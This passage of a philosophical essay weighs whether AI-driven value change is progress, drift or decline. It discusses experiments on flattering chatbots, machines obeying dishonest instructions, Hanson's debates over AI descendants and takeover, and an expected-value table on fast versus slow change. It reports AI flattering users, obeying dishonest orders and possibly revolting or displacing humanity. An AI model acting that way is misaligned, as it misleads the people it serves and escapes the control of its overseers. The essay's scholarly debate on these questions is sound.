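But Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other. They didn't compare either one with getting no advice or with asking a friend, and friends often take our side too. Participants described what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't check whether they did it. The smaller effect in the live conversations is probably the better guide to everyday life. Repairing a relationship also isn't always right, since a woman whose husband hits her may be better off leaving him.

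The same experiments could also support a more hopeful conclusion. If a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to make peace than a more candid one does, a company could help its customers by offering the candid one, though they might like it less.

### Moral benefits and lasting effects

In some experiments, using a machine made people behave better. Celso de Melo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who programmed a self-driving car in advance made more cooperative choices than people who decided while driving. Planning ahead seems to have made the immediate selfish reward less tempting. In 2022 Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues had groups play a game in which everyone could lose their money if the group didn't save enough. Groups cooperated more, and succeeded more often, when the players let artificial agents act for them, since the agents couldn't act out of fear or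 resentment during the game.

AI may also help people who disagree understand one another. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement its members might all accept. More than 5,000 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided after discussing them. Because Google built the system, an independent test would be useful.

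All of these effects, good and bad, appeared within a single study and mostly in people who had little at stake. For society to decline, the bad effects would have to last for years, change how people behave when they aren't using a machine, and outweigh the good ones. People could also prevent a decline by adapting, for instance by passing laws or learning to distrust flattery. A worrying effect in an experiment can therefore easily fail to cause a decline in society. American students' empathy scores rose in the years when nearly all of them were buying smartphones, though many writers feared the phones would make young people less caring.

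Television is a better example of a technology that did some lasting harm. Robert Putnam blamed it for part of the decline in American civic life, and Benjamin Olken tested this kind of claim in Indonesia, where mountains on Java block the signal to some villages and not others. Olken reported in 2009 that people in villages with better reception watched more television, took part in fewer local groups and trusted others less. But their village meetings were no worse, and officials stole no more from a local road project.

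A similar study of AI would be difficult because chatbots became available in most of the world at almost the same time. Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, but only for about four weeks, which is probably too short to change people's character.

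## What the decline reading implies for accepting change driven by AI

Nobody can yet measure what decades of living with AI will do to people's character. Some people see no need to wait for the measurements, because values have always changed and AI would only change them again. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Values have always changed in ways that the people who held them couldn't control.
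2. Those changes were acceptable.
3. Change driven by AI is relevantly similar.
4. Therefore change driven by AI is acceptable too.

Most people would accept that past change was largely beyond anyone's control. The Boston synod of 1679 listed the colony's sins but couldn't stop the colonists' grandchildren from becoming merchants. People disagree about whether past change was acceptable and whether change driven by AI resembles it.

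A change can be acceptable because nobody was to blame for it, or because it did no great harm. Villagers aren't to blame when an avalanche buries their church, but a mining company that sets off another can't use the first as an excuse. Similarly, people who couldn't control how values changed aren't to blame for the change, but that doesn't excuse a company that decides how to train an AI system. An argument for accepting change driven by AI because we accept past change therefore needs the stronger claim that past change did no great harm.

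AI could change values by changing people. For example, someone accustomed to a flattering chatbot might stop apologising to her friends. Values could also change if AI systems with their own values took over much of the work and power that people now have. Most published arguments concern the second possibility.

### Hanson on artificial descendants

Robin Hanson has compared AI with past change for more than a decade. He regards AI systems as descendants of humanity, because people make them and pass much of their culture on to them. In his 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he replaced the machines in a passage about the danger of AI with the word "descendants". The fear made just as much sense, since descendants who are stronger than us and want different things may destroy what we value.

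Hanson argued that humanity's power has grown faster and faster, and that values have changed faster whenever power has grown faster. People therefore see more change in a lifetime than their ancestors did, and have more reason to dislike the values of the younger, more powerful people around them. He made a similar reply to the philosopher David Chalmers in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012).

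In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) used the comparison to argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his summary, they argue that knowing how evolution or training formed a mind doesn't tell us what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like sucralose, an artificial sweetener. They conclude that nobody can tell what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful, and that most of the things those systems could want would lead them to kill us. They also argue that minds that feel joy are rare among possible minds, so whatever replaced us would probably have little value.

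Hanson objects that this argument would also apply to our biological descendants. Evolution and culture will change them too, and those who change may come to outnumber and overpower the rest. The argument then implies that they will kill the rest and won't be happy either. Anyone who accepts it would have to prevent any large group of changed descendants from existing, whether human or artificial.

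This is a good objection to the argument as Hanson states it, but it doesn't show that past change was acceptable. Someone who fears AI for these reasons could decide she should fear her distant descendants too. Hanson goes further in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, saying that people should accept digital minds changing their values in roughly the ways, and to roughly the degree, that humans would have changed without them.

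One reader of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responded with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to an engine's design would break it, but a competent engineer can choose changes that work. On this view, people who enjoy life can pass that on by deliberately creating others who enjoy it, and the danger is in leaving this to chance. Hanson, however, thinks selection kept past cultures viable without anyone designing them.

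### Speed, pliability and kind

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased conversations in which Hanson defended his view against the researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson was most concerned about the speed of change. He thought people would accept even a very different future if each generation changed by 1 percent. He thought an abrupt takeover would be much worse, partly because people would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

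Hanson says he isn't sure why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved experience. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human could experience a thousand years of gradual change in one calendar year, but the humans who share the world with it would experience only a year. If eighty years of ordinary value change happened in four, a country that votes every four years would have one election in which to respond instead of twenty, and no child would have grown up under the new norms before they changed again. The limited experiments that Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell recommend would hardly have time to produce results.

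Grace suggested that AI could have any values, whereas human values vary less because humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson replied that anthropologists have found extremely varied values, and that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared with us. Human values do vary enormously, but within limits. Every society that has lasted has cared for most of its children, since one that didn't would have died out. An engineer training a machine doesn't face that limit. Hanson expects companies to make AI resemble us anyway, because such products will sell. In Lantz's version, he claimed that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars*, and Grace answered that it can briefly pretend to care.

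How well training predicts what a mind will later want is partly a factual question. Commenting on a repost of Hanson's 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Falk Lieder wrote that a taste for sucralose had been predictable. Evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things such as sugar, and new substances can easily set them off. If he is right, developers could foresee many similar failures in AI. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. The two views are compatible, since developers might know that surprises are likely without knowing which ones to expect.

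Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry's comparison of AI with dogs. Breeders, rather than nature, decide which dogs reproduce, and most select for friendliness. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to release, and they want systems that don't harm their customers. But breeders also gave pugs flat faces because buyers found them charming, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Similarly, a company that selects chatbots for what customers like may end up with chatbots that flatter them.

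Calling AI systems descendants may also assume too much. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment pointed out that one could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but that would be no reason to treat it like one. Anyone who relies on the comparison has to show that AI resembles our children in the ways that matter.

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, points to one way in which change driven by AI may differ from earlier change. In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophet had promised that the dead would rise and bring better herds. Tens of thousands starved. Ideas that kill their believers tend not to last, because until now culture has needed living people to carry it. If AI systems carry culture too, ideas that are disastrous for people could keep spreading, and Kulveit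 considers this a threat to humanity's existence. This should trouble Hanson especially, because he thinks the failure of badly adapted groups once kept customs useful.

Hanson told Aaronson that people worry too much about AI's values and too little about law. He said that someone moving abroad asks whether the country has a stable legal system that respects property, not whether its people share her values. Aaronson replied that a Jew thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have wanted to look at the culture as well as the laws. John Paul II would have sided with Aaronson, because he feared what a majority could lawfully do to the right to life.

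### How believers in decline, drift and progress can answer

People who believe in decline deny that past change was acceptable, so they don't see it as a reason to accept more. They can agree with Hanson that change driven by AI will resemble past change, and fear it for that reason. They don't have to believe that everything has got worse. John Paul II, for example, welcomed the growing opposition to the death penalty, so he could have approved of AI that strengthened that opposition while opposing AI that made euthanasia seem normal.

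Someone who thinks values drift randomly may be content with present values, but she can't treat that as evidence about the next change. If past changes were like tosses of a fair coin, a run of good ones doesn't make the next one more likely to be good. She may also think most random changes would be for the worse. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that a very good future is fragile, because a society could get almost everything right and still lose most of its value through one serious moral mistake.

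A believer in progress thinks past moral change was mostly good, but may still deny that change driven by AI is similar. Whether it is depends on what made past change good. If people turned against slavery partly because escaped slaves described it to them, then people need to keep hearing from those whom a new norm harms. They would be less likely to do so if chatbots only told them what they wanted to hear, but a chatbot that showed them the best objections to their opinions might help more than any newspaper has.

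Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, once over the shock, would see a lot of good in the modern world, and that most past people would on reflection endorse the end of slavery. Hanson responded by listing things that would upset such visitors, including the neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and greater promiscuity. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old attitudes had served practical purposes, and that people might not miss them once those purposes had gone. He was bleak about AI, however, and expected it to drive change in a very different way.

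### Carlsmith's answer to Hanson

In answer to Hanson, Joe Carlsmith supposes for the sake of argument that, even without AI, human values would drift until future people made a world we would find worthless. In that case, he says, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it. The expected drift would not be a reason to let AI change values further.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad the ancient Greeks didn't make later people's values more Greek. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we somehow let the future fill with creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't prevented it.

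Carlsmith would rather ask whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad. Perhaps Aristotle would agree with us if someone explained to him why slavery is wrong. If so, stopping later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily say this, because he doubts that reasons had much to do with the change. He seems to believe that the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after reflection, and also that we should follow their example and leave the future alone. Carlsmith sees no reason to copy people whose restraint, on this account, led to something they would have hated.

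Carlsmith would leave room for values to change in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and he admits to some discomfort about controlling the values of future people at all. Hanson is much more uncomfortable with such control. In his 2012 comment, he used the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that try to prevent unwanted value change through detailed control. They would need either every team that builds AI to adopt approved values or the first successful team to stop all the others. He distrusts the concentration of power that either plan requires.

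These are reasons to worry about who would have the control, but they don't answer Carlsmith's logical point. If ordinary change would ruin the future, change driven by AI isn't safe just because it is ordinary. But a believer in decline can't simply adopt Carlsmith's conclusion, because the people who would exert the control are alive today and, if the believer is right, have already lost some of what they would need to know. Someone who believes in decline might try to stop further change, use AI to bring back older norms, refuse to teach machines present values, or hope, as Hanson does, that AI will renew the culture.

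### Stopping further change

The simplest response to moral decline is to stop further change before more is lost. Governments could limit the AI systems that companies train, and communities could keep AI out of their homes, as many Amish do with the telephone. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson worries that people will coordinate worldwide to prevent changes they dislike, as they did with nuclear energy, and that humanity will stay in the solar system and slowly decay. Hanson asked Grace to imagine people in 1960 trying to decide what all future computers could be like.

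Someone who believes in decline should worry instead that stopping now would preserve society at its lowest point so far. Lock-in is when one set of values becomes very hard to change. Someone who thinks the law has permitted a grave wrong for fifty years has less reason than most people to want lock-in today. Lock-in could also happen unintentionally. Lantz suggests that Hanson and the people who fear AI are both worried about dead ends, which a civilisation can drift into but can't drift out of.

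Tyrannies have always depended on people to carry out their orders, and people die or refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A government whose soldiers and censors were machines might never be refused. Nils Köbis and colleagues found that machines obeyed dishonest instructions more often than people did, which is a small sign of this danger. Any authority strong enough to stop value change throughout the world could probably make its own values permanent. Slowing change takes less power than stopping it, and leaves later governments more able to correct a mistake.

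Hanson's reply to Chalmers includes a gentler way to preserve old loyalties, which wouldn't require anyone to control the world. He would have the law enforce bequests that descendants receive only if they keep to a particular religion, custom or moral norm. But courts are reluctant to let the dead control how the living behave, and the money might crowd out the loyalty, as an offer of payment seems to have crowded out civic duty in Wolfenschiessen.

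### Bringing older norms back

AI could also help people recover what they have lost. Since 2023, Longbeard has offered Magisterium AI, a chatbot that uses Catholic documents to answer questions, and followers of other traditions could build something similar. A commenter on *Tradition Is Smarter Than You Are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought a decent AI could sort valuable traditions from worthless ones much better than a human.

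That is easy to believe of the steps in preparing manioc, but the machine would have to get a standard from somebody to judge a marriage vow. The commenter also noticed that people who rely on customs they don't understand are vulnerable to anyone who does understand them. For example, a company that knew which ritual held a congregation together could use it to sell insurance.

Believers in decline would also disagree about what to restore. Qutb wanted the Shari'a, while Gertrude Himmelfarb admired the thrift and chastity of Victorian chapels. Followers of either could use AI to persuade people, and winning a majority that way would not be evidence that they were right. Lewis would add that anyone who uses machines to shape other people's character has become one of his conditioners, even if that character is traditional.

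Alasdair MacIntyre's account of practices suggests another limit. A program that blocked every illegal move would stop a chess player from cheating without making him honest. Similarly, a couple who stay together because an AI assistant manages their quarrels may not have learned fidelity. An AI tutor that people choose and can switch off avoids most of these problems, but it will mainly reach people who already want to learn what it teaches.

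### Refusing the present as a target

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from recent decades, and developers then adjust them using the judgements of people alive today. If MacIntyre is right about modern moral language, the models are learning from fragments. If most modern writers use "vow" to mean a sincere plan, a model that learns from them will use the word the same way, and so will many of the people who talk to it. A believer in decline can therefore object to aligning AI with present values even if the alignment works perfectly.

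In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss a related doubt about which values AI should be aligned with. Evolution may have given people some of their values because those values helped them reproduce, whether or not they were correct. If so, it isn't obvious that AI should share them. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral outlooks have a say in what the system does. A follower of Thomas Aquinas might welcome being included, but Qutb would have refused, because he didn't regard God's law as one outlook among several. Someone also has to choose which outlooks to include, and that person will have present-day values too.

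An AI system will still have values if its developers refuse to give it present ones. In reply to Hanson, the person who reposted his 2012 comment argued that developers' choices determine what an AI system is like under any design, and that choosing blindly makes no moral difference. Older writing isn't a safe substitute either. A model that learned only from American books and newspapers printed before 1860 would learn George Fitzhugh's defence of slavery as well as Frederick Douglass's attacks on it. Developers would have to decide which to favour, and they would use a modern standard.

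A more modest proposal is to make AI systems good at explaining older moral concepts without requiring anyone to accept them. A couple about to marry could then ask what their great-grandparents meant by a vow and decide whether they mean the same by their own. This would preserve the concept for people who want it, though MacIntyre would doubt that anyone can fully understand a concept outside the way of life it belonged to.

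### Renewal through AI

Hanson hopes for something more drastic. In a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he says that his culture's songs, stories and festivals bring tears to his eyes, but that he no longer trusts that culture and can't stay loyal to its key norms. He estimates that the world has a little over half a century's worth of progress left, at the old rate, before a falling population halts innovation. Digital minds, which could be AI systems or emulations (computer copies of human brains), might arrive before then.

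In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he asks whether digital minds would restore the conditions under which cultures used to improve. He expects selection among them to be harsh. Companies could make new digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so wages would soon fall to subsistence unless governments intervened. Groups with bad customs would then fail as peasant communities once did. He is less sure about variety, because cheap communication makes cultures more alike, but groups might manage the change to digital life differently. He sees no reason to think that digital minds would drift at a very different rate from ours, once we allow for their faster pace.

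Hanson argues that strict alignment has a drawback. If humans effectively enslave digital minds, those minds may be unable to form separate cultures, and everyone's culture will keep drifting until the digital minds revolt. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* adds that most people oppose giving capitalism more control over human life but seem more willing to let it control AI. Competition could then produce better-adapted cultures among AIs. He thinks people could spoil this by loving AI so much that they protect it from the market, or by fearing it so much that they tie it to human culture.

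One reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be better adapted, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson can reply that AI will inherit a good deal from us and keep some of it. But competition for profit would preserve the songs and festivals he loves only if they were profitable. Selection for profit would be drift, just like the old selection for survival. Fred Hirsch and Michael Sandel blamed markets for part of the moral loss, so they would hardly expect a harsher market to repair it. If digital minds can suffer, keeping vast numbers of them in poverty would itself be a moral disaster.

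Hanson judges a successor partly by whether it can keep adapting, as the title of The Trajectory's interview with him, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, shows. His remedy may appeal to people who accept that standard, but it would restore nothing to someone who mourns a lost faith.

Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects ideologies to emerge in which AI replacing humanity is not a catastrophe. He thinks people will adopt them to relieve the pain of thinking about AI's risks. He may be right about their appeal, but that doesn't make them false. Similarly, people's fondness for their own youth doesn't prove that nothing has been lost since.

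Hanson has since put more weight on a different remedy, deliberate steering. In *The End Of Culture* (2026) he says the most promising fixes all use it to replace accidental variation and selection. This brings him closer to Carlsmith, and to the kind of control he warned against in 2012. A reader of *The End Of Culture* objected that a company can define its members and goals, but a modern society can't easily decide who is steering or which values count as adaptation.

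### Fast change or slow change

People have to decide how quickly to let AI change things before they know whether the result will be progress, drift or decline. A calculation with invented numbers can show how far the decision depends on their answer. Suppose that the two policies have these values:

| | Progress | Drift | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast change | +10 | 0 | −20 |
| Slow, reversible change | +6 | 0 | −5 |

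Fast change brings more benefit than slow change if it is progress, and much more harm if it is decline. Let *p* be the probability of progress and *d* the probability of decline. Fast change is worth 10*p* − 20*d* on average, and slow change is worth 6*p* − 5*d*. The difference is 4*p* − 15*d*, so fast change is better only if progress is more than 3.75 times as probable as decline. The probability of drift doesn't affect the comparison, because both policies are worth 0 if the change is drift.

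Someone who gives progress a probability of 50 percent, drift 30 percent and decline 20 percent should choose slow change, which is worth +2 to her, over fast change, which is worth +1. This is so even though she thinks progress is two and a half times as likely as decline. If she gave progress 60 percent, drift 30 and decline 10, fast change would be better, at +4 against +3.1 for slow change. A pessimist who thinks decline is more than 1.2 times as likely as progress would do better with no change at all, if he could keep things as they are without losing anything.

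A reformer and a traditionalist could both use this table, even if they mean opposite things by progress. If each thinks AI is as likely to push values the wrong way as the right way, the ratio is 1 for both, and both should prefer slow change.

The zeros for drift assume that its good and bad effects cancel out. If MacAskill is right that good futures are fragile, drift would do harm on average. Suppose drift is worth −8 when change is fast and −2 when it is slow. The person who gave progress 60 percent would then value fast change at +1.6 and slow change at +2.5, so she should switch to preferring slow change.

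Hanson would probably dispute the +6 for slow progress, because he thinks innovation may stop before slow change has brought its benefits. If slow progress were worth only +2, fast change would be better whenever progress was more than about 1.9 times as likely as decline. People dying of diseases that faster research might cure would have a similar objection.

The calculation depends most on the −5, which is right only if people notice a slow decline and undo most of it. Suppose they manage this with probability *r*, and otherwise lose 20, as they would in a fast decline. The expected loss from a slow decline is then 20 − 15*r*, and fast change is better if progress is more than 3.75*r* times as likely as decline. If people can reverse the change only two times in five, that threshold falls to 1.5. If they can never reverse it, fast change is better whenever progress has any chance, because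 a slow decline would lose as much as a fast one and slow progress would gain less.

Even small changes can be hard to reverse. The Haifa day-care centres fined late parents for only twelve weeks, but parents kept coming late after the fine ended. With AI, people may lose the skills they would need to go back. A hospital can stop using software to find growths in the bowel only if its doctors can still find them unaided, and a family can stop using a robot to care for an old man only if somebody knows how to look after him. Some people would therefore have to keep doing these tasks without AI, even when that was slower and cost more. Governments could also write laws that expire unless parliament renews them, so that nobody would have to prove harm to end an experiment.

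If change is slow enough, though, it can outlast everyone who remembers what came before. Danforth could still question people who remembered the first churches. After a change that took eighty years, almost nobody would be left to ask, and people would have to rely on written records and on communities that had never adopted the new ways.
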